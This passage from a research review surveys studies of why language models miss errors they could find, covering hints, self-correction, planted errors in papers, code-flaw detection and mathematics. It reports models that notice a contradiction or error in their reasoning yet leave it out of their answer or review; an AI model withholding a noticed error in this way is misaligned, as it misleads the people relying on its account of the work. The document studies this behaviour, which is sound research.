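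Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected 40% to 50% of errors in all but the three weakest models. Many of the corrected errors were on questions that the models could sometimes answer without the cue. When Llama-3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times, it reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors.

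The problem with this experiment is that the first token also carries information. Someone who never knew which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might still guess Paris if told that the answer starts with "P". Sok and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong first tokens that were equally informative. They took questions for which the right first token was not among the model's leading candidates, and paired those with the same type of answer, such as a city. The model answered each question twice, once starting with the right first token and once with the right first token for the paired question. Every token was right for one question and wrong for the other, so tokens that are easy to continue could not bias the result. The researchers also matched the two tokens by the probability the model had given them beforehand.

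If the cue only gave the model information, the model should have been equally confident continuing a right start and a wrong one. The four models tested were more confident after the right start on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance, so they recognised the right start to some extent. This recognition did not show in whether they changed their answers. Llama-3.1 8B abandoned its original answer on 74% of the questions after a right start and 78% after a wrong one.

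Recognising the right start to an answer was also much easier than finding it. The researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 different first characters and keep the answer in which it was most confident. At least one attempt was right for two-thirds of the questions, but the search helped little because the model usually preferred its own wrong start, even though it could often tell the right start from a comparable wrong one.

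In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem in larger models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it after reading the passage that originally preceded it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly.

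Models had particular trouble when a question reversed the order in which the source gave a fact. A model may know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there. When given answer options, the models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, so they could recognise answers they had failed to produce.

The gap between storage and recall partly comes from how the researchers defined the terms. They counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded at at least one of two tasks, but as known only if the model answered all four questions about it correctly most of the time. Even a model with no special difficulty in recall would do worse on the stricter test.

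Both studies concern factual recall and neither tested hints about errors, so applying them to error finding is an inference. A reviewer can see from the table in the report that 200 test cases were in the training data, but it has to recall the rule that makes this important. Naming the type of error might then work like the first token of an answer, by starting a line of thought that the model can complete. Encoding specificity would also suggest that the hint should use the terms in which the model learned about the problem, such as "data leakage", the usual name for this kind of overlap.

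### Knowledge that does not affect the answer

A model may retrieve a fact and still not use it. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that had to choose what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model wrote that murder would not prevent someone from going to jail and would probably cause it, but then chose "go to jail" as its answer.

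Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied this problem with questions like Jo's about the car wash, in which a tempting detail (the short distance) conflicts with a hidden constraint, or unstated requirement (the car has to be there). A model that says "drive" may have understood this, or it may simply favour the more cautious answer. To distinguish between these possibilities, the researchers wrote four versions of each of 100 everyday scenarios:

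- the original, with the constraint unstated;
- a version in which the constraint no longer applies, but the misleading detail remains;
- a version that states the constraint in an added sentence;
- a version with a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place.

In the version without the constraint, someone might be going to the car wash only to buy an air freshener, so walking would be sensible. The neutral sentence tests whether any extra text at that point would help.

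| Accuracy (%) | Original | Constraint removed | Constraint stated | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 79.2 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6 | 60.4 | 92.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 93.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.2 | 76.5 | 94.4 | 69.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 69.4 |

Seven of the 14 models, including Llama-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did much worse when the constraint no longer applied. Some of their success on the original questions must have come from a tendency to choose the cautious answer. Two models had the opposite tendency and five were roughly balanced. Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked above GPT-5.4 on the original questions alone, although GPT-5.4 was better at judging whether the constraint applied.

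Stating the constraint helped nearly every model. The researchers measured the benefit against a version with a neutral sentence, which overstates it because the neutral sentence lowered accuracy in all 14 models. Llama-4, for example, gained 29 percentage points over the neutral version but only 13 over the original question. With either baseline, the benefit came from what the sentence said, not from adding a sentence.

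The researchers found similar results when they gave six models hints at four levels, from slight to almost explicit, and compared each hint with matched neutral text. Accuracy rose with every level of hint, but with the neutral text it stayed within four points of the score without a hint.

To find out whether the models had registered the constraint before anyone stated it, the researchers trained linear probes on two open models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the prompt from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading. These probes predicted whether the constraint applied, and were right for 94.5% of prompts in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 50% for guessing.

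A probe can detect information that the model does not use. It may also respond to systematic wording differences between the two kinds of prompt, although the researchers tested it on scenarios that were not in its training data. The probe's output correlated only weakly with how strongly each model preferred the right answer (0.13 and 0.22). Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the constraint was present in the models but had little influence on the decision.

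They then tested for influence directly with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They recorded the activations at the last token of the version that stated the constraint and inserted them at the same point while the model processed the original question. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the preference for the right answer over the tempting one by 6.4 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 590. Inserting the same activations where the constraint didn't apply lowered the preference for the right answer by only 0.8 nats. This counts against the possibility that the patch simply copied the answer "drive", which would have been wrong there.

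In GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure changed the preference by only −0.07 nats. The researchers call this a textbook case of information that is present but doesn't reach the decision. The evidence is weaker than that, because they patched only one layer at one position, and they acknowledge that a wider intervention might have worked. GPT-OSS-20B also answered 94.1% of the questions correctly when the prompt stated the constraint, so the information could reach its decision by some route.

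### Why listing preconditions made models too cautious

Li, Krishnan and Padman tested four prompts on ten models to see whether they would help the models notice unstated requirements. The prompts asked the models to list preconditions before answering, reason step by step, break down the goal, or imagine that a key resource was absent. Listing preconditions worked best, but it raised accuracy on the original questions by only four percentage points on average, and it lowered accuracy by about 40 points when the constraint didn't apply.

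All four prompts increased how often the models mentioned the requirement, from 30–50% of answers to 84–96%. But the models mentioned it whether or not it applied, and after mentioning it they tended to choose the cautious answer. Reasoning modes had a similar effect in the four models tested, and a larger reasoning budget made almost no difference. In signal detection terms, the prompts mostly lowered the threshold for caution.

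Some of this effect may come from the scoring. A single model, Qwen3-32B, scored every answer and might have misjudged some that mentioned the requirement and then correctly set it aside. This is worth checking because the drop was large. Several leading models went from getting most of the constraint-free questions right to getting most of them wrong.

The result still suggests that an AI reviewer that has to list every way test data can leak into training data may start objecting to reports of studies that kept the two separate.

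### Errors the model notices but leaves out

A model's written reasoning can show whether it noticed an error but left it out of its answer. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 did this. The problem said that Mariah used a quarter of a skein of yarn and her grandmother used half. It also said that a skein is 364 yards long and that Mariah used 182 yards, which is half a skein rather than a quarter.

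DeepSeek-R1 returned to the conflict repeatedly in its reasoning and wrote "So that contradicts." It then decided to ignore the fraction and gave a final answer of 364 yards, without mentioning the contradiction. A reader could not have known from that answer that the problem was faulty or that the model had disregarded part of it.

The researchers built 1,200 mathematical problems with flaws of this and other kinds. They gave each problem to 15 models twice, once as it stood and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. On average, the models' answers identified the flaw 26% of the time without the instruction and 66% with it. The gap was largest for OpenAI's o4-mini, which went from 4.0% to 74.2%. Newer models have since replaced all 15, so the present size of the gap is uncertain.

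The length of the responses suggests that some models noticed more flaws than they reported. On the easier problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.7 times as much when the problem was flawed as when it was sound, and o3-mini wrote 3.9 times as much. With the instruction to check, DeepSeek-R1's responses to flawed problems were almost as short as its responses to sound ones. It may have stopped reconsidering the problem once the instruction allowed it to say that the problem made no sense. But length is only indirect evidence, since a contradiction could also make a model write more without the model identifying it.

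Li, Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for completing tasks and gives them little reason to question the input. They asked models to solve problems, and a model that picks one of two conflicting numbers at least produces a solution. Models may withhold fewer errors when asked to assess a paper, because that request already invites criticism. The researchers did not try the instruction on sound problems, so they could not measure how many false alarms it caused.

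Models can even recover from an error without acknowledging it in their reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into models' reasoning. On one set of problems, three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 carried the mistake through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases.

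The pattern persisted when Phan and colleagues hid the original question, leaving the models with only the faulty reasoning to work from. This makes it less likely that the models had ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. The researchers conclude that the models had detected the mistake internally. They also found a direction in the models' activations associated with these recoveries, and strengthening it made the models better at identifying mistakes.

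Models recovered from their own mistakes much less often than from inserted ones. Phan and colleagues report that the models corrected faulty reasoning in their final answer in at most 1.9% of ordinary runs. That figure understates recovery, because most ordinary runs contained no mistake to correct. Among the same model's runs that did contain a mistake, about 11% ended in the right answer. This is still far below the rate for inserted mistakes, perhaps because a model that makes its own error is more likely to have a lasting misunderstanding.

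### The self-correction blind spot

Another explanation applies only when a model checks its own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same mistake in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained the question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 is 3". In the other, the wrong answer was in the model's own reply, which the model could continue. Models often corrected the mistake in the user's message but not the one in their own reply.

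Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and defines its size as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot would be 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without a reasoning mode was 64.5%. Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, because each model had corrected many of the same errors when they were in the user's message.

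The proposed cause is training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, in the examples that developers use to train assistants. The typical example in ordinary datasets contained none, because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. The typical example contained 30 in one dataset generated by reasoning models and 170 in another. When Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 such examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Nearly all the examples were about subjects other than mathematics, but the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a habit of correction more than new facts.

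Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89% without training, which suggests that the models already had the ability to correct it. But "Wait" also hints that something is wrong. Because the test material contained only errors, the figure doesn't show whether the word might also lead models to abandon right answers.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) instead attributes the blind spot to the way an error propagates through a model's computations as it generates text. The training experiment favours Tsui's explanation, because the same kind of network lost most of its blind spot after training on different examples. But training also changes those computations, so the two accounts may be compatible.

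Later work suggests that reasoning models have largely overcome this problem. In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning they corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, which measured how often models explicitly rejected a wrong claim when asked to check their work. The claim appeared either only in the model's own earlier reasoning or also in a second copy, labelled as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the claim 0% of the time without the copy and 87% of the time when the copy was labelled as a memory. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B already rejected it 77% of the time without the copy, and none of the labels made a statistically significant difference. Another reasoning model, Qwen3-30B, improved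 significantly only with the memory label.

Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the label. But the second copy also repeated the wrong claim in isolation, which showed the model what to check. That is a strong hint by the definition used here, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. It does add evidence of unreported errors, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning that the earlier claim was wrong.

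An AI reviewer usually reads other people's work in the user's message, and the models in Tsui's test did best with errors placed there. The blind spot therefore can't explain why a reviewer misses errors in a submitted paper. The blind spot could matter when a model reviews a program it wrote earlier in the same conversation, or reconsiders its own favourable verdict. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes moving such reviews to a new session for this reason, but doesn't measure the blind spot.

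### Reconsidering a first answer

Most of a model's own mistakes are harder for it to correct than mistakes inserted for an experiment. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Studies of what models do after they reach a first answer also suggest that models have difficulty correcting their own mistakes.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasoning of eight models on mathematical problems. These models often continue to reason after they have found an answer, apparently to check it. More than 90% of these further passages ended with the same answer or another correct one, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Many of the confirmed answers were already right, so the gain in accuracy is a better measure of the checking than the 90% figure. The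 extra reasoning made up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tried to separate noticing a mistake from fixing it. Five models chose one of four explanations for each answer to a mathematical question, then saw their choice and could revise it. The models were about 3 to 21 times as likely to revise a wrong choice as a right one, so they could partly distinguish between the two, yet their overall accuracy hardly changed. People recruited online, following the same procedure, improved their average accuracy from 83% to 88%.

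The researchers then told the models whether each choice was right or wrong. After a wrong choice, picking at random from the other three would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its mistakes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but GPT-4o performed at chance, and Llama-3.1 and Mistral Large corrected only 17%. Being told that a choice was wrong was therefore not enough for most of these models to correct it. Either they lacked the knowledge to find the right explanation, or they could not give up their first interpretation of the question.

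### Which observations tell the explanations apart

A general instruction to check for errors supplies no knowledge about the subject, so if it is enough to make a model identify an error, the model already had the knowledge it needed. In the tests with flawed premises, the instruction raised the average success rate from 26% to 66%, so missing knowledge explains at most about half of the flaws that the models failed to report unprompted. But the other three explanations all predict this improvement, since the instruction could have made the models retrieve the knowledge, give it more weight, or mention what they had already noticed.

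A model's written reasoning can sometimes show which explanation is right. If the reasoning mentions the error, the model has retrieved it, and the verdict helps to separate the remaining explanations. A reviewer that notes the 200 shared cases has failed to use what it found if it calls the result convincing, but has failed only to report the error if it calls the result unconvincing without giving a reason. Reasoning that doesn't mention the error is much weaker evidence, because the models tested by Phan and colleagues recovered from mistakes they never mentioned.

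Failed retrieval and unused knowledge are the hardest explanations to tell apart from a model's outputs alone. Both predict that naming the type of error will help more than adding neutral text of the same length. Probes and patching can in principle distinguish between them, but the patching evidence comes from two open models and everyday questions. That evidence is a reason to take unused knowledge seriously in AI reviewing, but it provides no estimate of how often unused knowledge causes a reviewing model to miss an error.

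The source of the errors also affects which explanation looks best. Researchers who insert mistakes often choose simple ones that the model can clearly recognise, such as a wrong sum, so missing knowledge will seem unimportant. Missing knowledge seems much more important when the mistakes are the model's own, because a model that got something wrong may not know enough to recognise the error. The errors in a submitted paper are usually someone else's, so the model does not necessarily share the misunderstanding behind them, but they may be much subtler than a wrong sum. A single paper could contain one error that the model noticed but did not report and another that it would not understand even if told exactly where it was.

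## How much error finding depends on hints in papers, code and mathematics

Some hints barely help a model find an error, while others largely determine whether it does. In one test, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that a program contained a bug hardly improved its chance of exposing the bug. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to explain a security flaw in any of eight attempts when given the whole file, but explained at least part of it in all eight when given only the faulty function. Much of this variation comes from differences in how much the hints revealed and how capable the models were. Many of the studies also left out material without errors, so they can't show whether a hint made a model more accurate or only more critical.

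### Scientific papers

The most direct comparison is in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026). Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Some errors changed a number in the abstract so that it no longer matched the results, some reversed a conclusion, and others misdescribed a figure. Alharbi left the evidence against each altered statement in the paper, so a careful reader could catch the error.

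When given an ordinary request to review the papers, two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reported 12.1% of the errors Alharbi had planted. Alharbi then added an instruction to check the abstract's numbers against the results and tables, and the claims about figures against the figures. This raised the rate to 22.2%, a hint gap of about ten percentage points. The models still missed nearly four in five errors, even though the instruction came close to naming the types that had been planted.

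Detection rates differed widely between types of error. With the ordinary request, Pixtral-Large caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a result described as significant with a p-value of 0.08. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

Both models were well behind the frontier, so these rates are a poor guide to what the best current systems would find. Alharbi also used the checking instruction only on papers with planted errors, so its effect on false alarms is unknown. False alarms are a concern here because half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had never received.

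Zubeldia and colleagues tested stronger models in a similar way. They compared their one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions on how to check a paper's mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency. They used 15 papers from astrophysics and 15 from machine learning.

| Planted errors found, one sentence → long instructions (%) | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
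|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 → 61.3 | 63.9 → 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 → 53.3 | 43.9 → 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 → 37.3 | 11.1 → 51.1 |

The weakest model gained most from the full instructions in both fields. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found more errors with a single-sentence prompt than either of the other models did with the full instructions. The full instructions helped GPT-5.5 only slightly there, but a shorter version raised the share of errors it found to 68.9%. Each field had only about 180 planted errors, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

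With the instructions, GPT-5.5 found 17 percentage points more of the planted errors in the machine-learning papers, and its clearly false flags on the unaltered copies fell from 12 to 9. Its false-positive rate, the share of flags that were clearly false, still rose because it raised only about half as many flags in total. Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate on the astrophysics papers rose from 1.0% to 5.2%.

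The instructions worked partly because they led models to do more checking. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a version of Claude that can open files and run programs. It had these tools with both requests. With the one-sentence request, it read each astrophysics paper, replied without running any calculations, and found 28.8% of the errors. With the long instructions, which described the checks, it wrote and ran 21 scripts across the same papers and found 61.0%.

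Instructions helped much less when the evidence was in another document. Some planted errors misstated a cited paper's findings. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 caught 22% of these with a one-sentence prompt and 18% with the instructions, while in machine learning its rate doubled from 29% to 58%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models know the machine-learning literature better and can judge more claims from memory. Their own reviewing system, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Claude Code could also have fetched the papers but never did.

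Asking a model only to find errors is a stronger hint than giving it a checklist. Xi and colleagues did this in FLAWS, a test with 713 pairs, each made up of a machine-learning paper and a planted error that undermines one of its main claims. GPT 5, the best of five models, included the error in its list of up to ten suspect passages 39.1% of the time, and in its first three 19.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, including the error in its list of up to ten 19.8% of the time. The test doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so part of GPT 5's lead may come from guessing more, since it typically listed nine passages and Gemini four.

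FLAWS can't be used to measure a hint gap, because Xi and colleagues explicitly asked for errors and did not also ask for ordinary reviews. They chose the explicit request partly because of an earlier experiment by Liu and Shah. In that experiment, GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws in 13 papers when asked for a general review but did better when asked specifically for errors.

To build FLAWS, Xi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 plant errors, then asked a fresh copy of the same model to find each one, with the hint that someone had introduced an error by breaking a claim. By their counts, GPT 5 found 726 of the 1,358 errors that reached this stage and Gemini found 1,411 of 2,971, or about half in each case. The researchers discarded every error found this way, so FLAWS contains only errors that the hint was not enough to expose, and its scores are too low to represent errors in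 general. GPT 5 later found 31% of its own surviving errors, but with a different request and more lenient scoring.

Ordinary reviews also miss many errors of logic. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several reviewing systems on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system, the paper's own, listed the error among the weaknesses in 27% of cases. In some of the cases it failed, it had recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

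Litvak's test on psychology papers gives a higher rate. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 planted errors and Claude Opus 4.8 found 52. Running the same model three times found no new errors, but all the general-purpose models together found 91, and adding two commercial tools brought the total to 93. Litvak reports that the remaining seven were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had disclosed every measure they used. Fox and colleagues had similar trouble getting a model to notice facts missing from medical notes until they gave it a list to check.

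A hint about one problem may also displace others from a review. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review 72 student statistics projects with and without checklists based on expert advice and course notes, limiting each review to 15 points. In one set of 16 projects, a reviewer with the checklists objected about 13 times that the students had not compared their model with a simpler one, while the reviewer without checklists never did. Yet the AI raised a similar share of the human reviewers' criticisms either way, 36% with the checklists and 32% without.

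The reviewer without checklists more often caught faults in the code, such as programs that ran smoothly but computed the wrong quantity. Agreement with human reviewers doesn't measure the share of errors found, since either side may be wrong. But the result suggests that testing a checklist only on the errors it lists can be misleading, because the score would reflect the reviewer's gains but not the errors it had stopped reporting.

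### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious security flaws in widely used software, including old ones in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. People soon disputed whether small, cheap models could have found the same flaws, and much of the dispute was about how much help the small models had received.

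In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the single function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, along with some context about its role, and asked them to assess its security. All eight reported the flaw. Only one of the eight recovered the whole published explanation of the harder OpenBSD flaw, and another declared the code robust even though it had been given the faulty function.

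Fort then tested whether the models would still report a flaw in the FreeBSD function after its developers had repaired it. Six models examined each version three times. They reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Only one model was right every time. For most of the others, reporting the flaw in the faulty code was weak evidence that they had understood it. Fort acknowledges that the prompt probably encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities.

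Fort founded AISLE, whose business is an AI system for finding and repairing security flaws. The post's main conclusion, that the system around a model matters more than the model, favours that business. Semgrep, which published its own test on 17 April, sells software that scans code for flaws, so it also has an interest in its conclusion that models do better when conventional tools first pick out the suspicious code.

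Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compared how well five models found flaws when given the whole file and when given only the faulty function, with eight attempts per flaw in each condition. The prompt in both conditions was to "find the vulnerability in this file", which indicated that a flaw existed. The table gives the results for the three leading commercial models.

| Runs out of 8 in which the main finding explained at least part of the flaw | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
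|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the improvement for Claude and GPT-5.4 came from being told the flaw's location. Knowing only that the file contained a flaw was rarely enough. Strict scoring explains part of the gap. In seven of the eight whole-file runs on FreeBSD, Claude identified the right function, but only after proposing a different flaw, and Semgrep did not accept a corrected answer as the main finding. A person who read the whole response could still have followed up on that function. On OpenBSD, Claude never mentioned the right function.

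Gemini scored zero in all eight function-only runs on FreeBSD because it recognised the general nature of the flaw but not the detail that the scoring required. On OpenBSD it missed the flaw entirely, even when shown only the function. Semgrep reports no runs on repaired code, so its figures, unlike those from Fort's follow-up, can't be used to distinguish understanding from a tendency to report flaws in any code.

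Semgrep also argues that models find these flaws reliably once they have a precise description of how the flaws work. It cited AISLE's prompts as an example but did not test the claim itself. Fort describes those prompts as giving the function and its context, while *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an outside essay on the dispute, describes them as including the vulnerability to look for. If the essay is right, the eight models had little left to discover.

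Before Semgrep published, Fort had answered part of this objection with a test that did not tell the models which function to examine. *System Over Model* describes a program that examines each file in a codebase separately. The program has a cheap model write a short briefing on the file, then sends a request to find flaws and further requests to challenge each finding. Six models each ran this process three times on the complete 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and correctly reported no such flaw in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired version.

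Three models were in both of Fort's tests. With the isolated function, they caught the flaw in all nine runs and raised false alarms in four out of nine. With the whole file and the rounds of challenge, they caught it in six and raised one false alarm. The samples are small, but the process seems to have made the models more cautious as well as less dependent on a hint.

Fort also ran the process on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code, where nobody knew which files contained flaws. It flagged hundreds of possible flaws. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with help from coding assistants, and reported several bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed as real and previously unfixed. This is good evidence that small models can find errors without being told where they are, although the models' instructions included examples of common kinds of flaw and a person had to sort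 the results. Fort also found that the process reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had discovered earlier in another program.

An outside attempt to repeat the result, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the same process on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first. A second run reported it, but among so many false alarms that a reader could easily have overlooked it.

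None of these tests shows how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that favourable reports from companies using Mythos don't necessarily imply a large jump in detection, because earlier models might have found the same problems. AISLE has since advertised that its system found three more FreeBSD vulnerabilities after Anthropic finished its work there.

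### Knowing that a bug exists

Semgrep's models were always told that there was something to find. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this information helps. The researchers, most of them at the software company Salesforce, collected 173 faulty programs that models had written for programming-contest problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests, so its bug was not obvious.

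In one condition, the researchers told a model that the program had a bug and asked for a test to expose it. In the other, the model first had to decide whether the program was correct, and wrote a test only if it thought the program was wrong. A vague suspicion wasn't enough in either condition, because a test succeeded only if it gave a valid input and the right output, and the faulty program produced a different output.

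| Bugs exposed (%) | Model decides whether there is a bug | Model knows there is a bug | Hint gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 17.9 | 52.0 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0 | 68.8 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.9 | 65.3 | −0.6 |
| Average of all 12 models | 49.9 | 61.3 | 11.4 |

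The hint changed the result by one program out of 173 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B. The wording of the request partly explains the small gaps. Asking whether a program is correct already calls for scrutiny, so the stronger models had probably begun looking for a failure before they were told there was one. They might have done worse with a request as open as "assess this program".

Bansal and colleagues also argue that the hint can do harm. On the programs that each model had correctly judged faulty, six of the 12 models, including both Claude models, wrote successful tests more often when they had made that judgement themselves than when the researchers had told them the program was faulty. The researchers suggest that a model told there is a bug has to produce a test even when it has no good candidate.

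The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why this is hard to interpret. It correctly judged about 136 of the programs faulty and exposed the bugs in about 121 of them. When it knew about the bugs in advance, it exposed them in about 112 of the same 136 and in ten of the 37 programs it had previously judged correct, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

Chance could produce much of this pattern. A model often labels a program faulty because it has just found an input that breaks it, so the selected programs are ones where the first attempt went well. Some second attempts will go worse with or without a hint. Likewise, some of the ten recovered bugs might have turned up on a second attempt without the hint. Repeating the original request without the hint would have been a useful control.

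When models in the study had passed a faulty program as correct, knowing that it had a bug enabled them to expose the bug only 34% of the time on average, so for most of these programs a warning was not enough.

A misleading hint can be worse than none. In a second task, the models had to repair the programs, sometimes with a test meant to expose the bug. On average, they repaired 47.6% of the programs without a test and 45.9% with one from an outside source. Some of the tests were wrong, and the researchers found that models did worse with a test that failed to expose the bug than with no test.

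### The first wrong step in mathematics

In mathematics, finding an error can be separated from knowing the right answer. Tyen and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, which struggled to find even clear-cut logical mistakes but could correct a mistake when given its location. A small classifier trained on other kinds of task was better at finding the mistakes than a large model prompted to look for them.

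In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave models the correct solution to a problem and asked them to identify the first wrong step in an incorrect one. They told the models that every solution they were checking was wrong. The dataset contained 1,002 wrong solutions to school problems and 2,077 to harder ones, each labelled with its first wrong step.

The researchers tested the model under three conditions. In the first, it received only the problem and the wrong solution. In the second, it also received a reference solution. In the third, it first rewrote the reference solution to follow the student's method, then used that version for comparison. Random guessing would be right 18% of the time on the school problems and 10% on the harder ones.

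| First wrong step found, no reference → reference → rewritten reference (%) | School problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5 → 63.6 → 64.6 | 39.3 → 43.7 → 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 → 62.4 → 64.8 | 24.1 → 39.5 → 47.9 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro, built for teaching | 54.9 → 64.1 → 63.7 | 42.5 → 49.7 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math, built for solving problems | 45.0 → 30.4 → 19.1 | 21.9 → 28.5 → 21.5 |

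The reference solution is a strong hint in that it supplies all the mathematics the student got wrong, yet GPT-4o gained only nine points on the school problems and four on the harder ones. The reference may have three steps where the student's solution has six, and may use a different method, so that no lines match. The model still has to find where the two solutions diverge. Rewriting the reference in the student's style helped further in most cases, which supports this explanation.

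Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak relationship between whether a model could solve a problem and whether it could locate the mistake, so missing knowledge explains little of the failure to find errors. Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved the problems well but was worse at locating mistakes in the school set when it had the answer. When it rewrote the reference solution, it often left the student's first mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the known answer. Human checkers judged only 70% of its rewritten solutions correct, compared with more than 93% for most of the other models.

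The scoring gives no credit to a model that names the step after the right one. The researchers found that models tended to place a misunderstanding of the question much later than it occurred, perhaps because its effects show only in a later calculation. A teacher might still find such an answer useful.

Models of the same period also tended to accept mistakes in a user's question. Zeng and colleagues tested 13 of them on a mixture of faulty and sound questions without telling them to check for errors, and their average F1 score for noticing errors was 47%. Flagging every question as faulty would have scored 67%, so the low average suggests that the models seldom objected. An assistant often has good reason to ignore errors of spelling, grammar and punctuation, and GPT-4o scored 7% on these, compared with 73% on factual errors.

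Examples were effective hints in that study. With three sample questions and suitable replies in the prompt, the small model Llama-3.1 8B raised its score from 42% to 82%, well above what it would get by flagging every question. Training on such examples raised the score to 90%. However, the sound questions came from a separate collection, so the trained model may partly have learned to recognise their style.

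The stronger models no longer fit the sharp division that Tyen and colleagues described between repairing errors and finding them. Given a one-sentence prompt that didn't mention errors, GPT-5.5 found about six in ten of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues had planted. Claude Opus 4.6 exposed three-quarters of the bugs in *VIBEPASS* without being told that the programs were faulty. Both tasks differ from locating a wrong step in a calculation, so these results don't measure how much models have improved at that. Both models have newer successors, which may need hints less.

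### Where hints make the most difference

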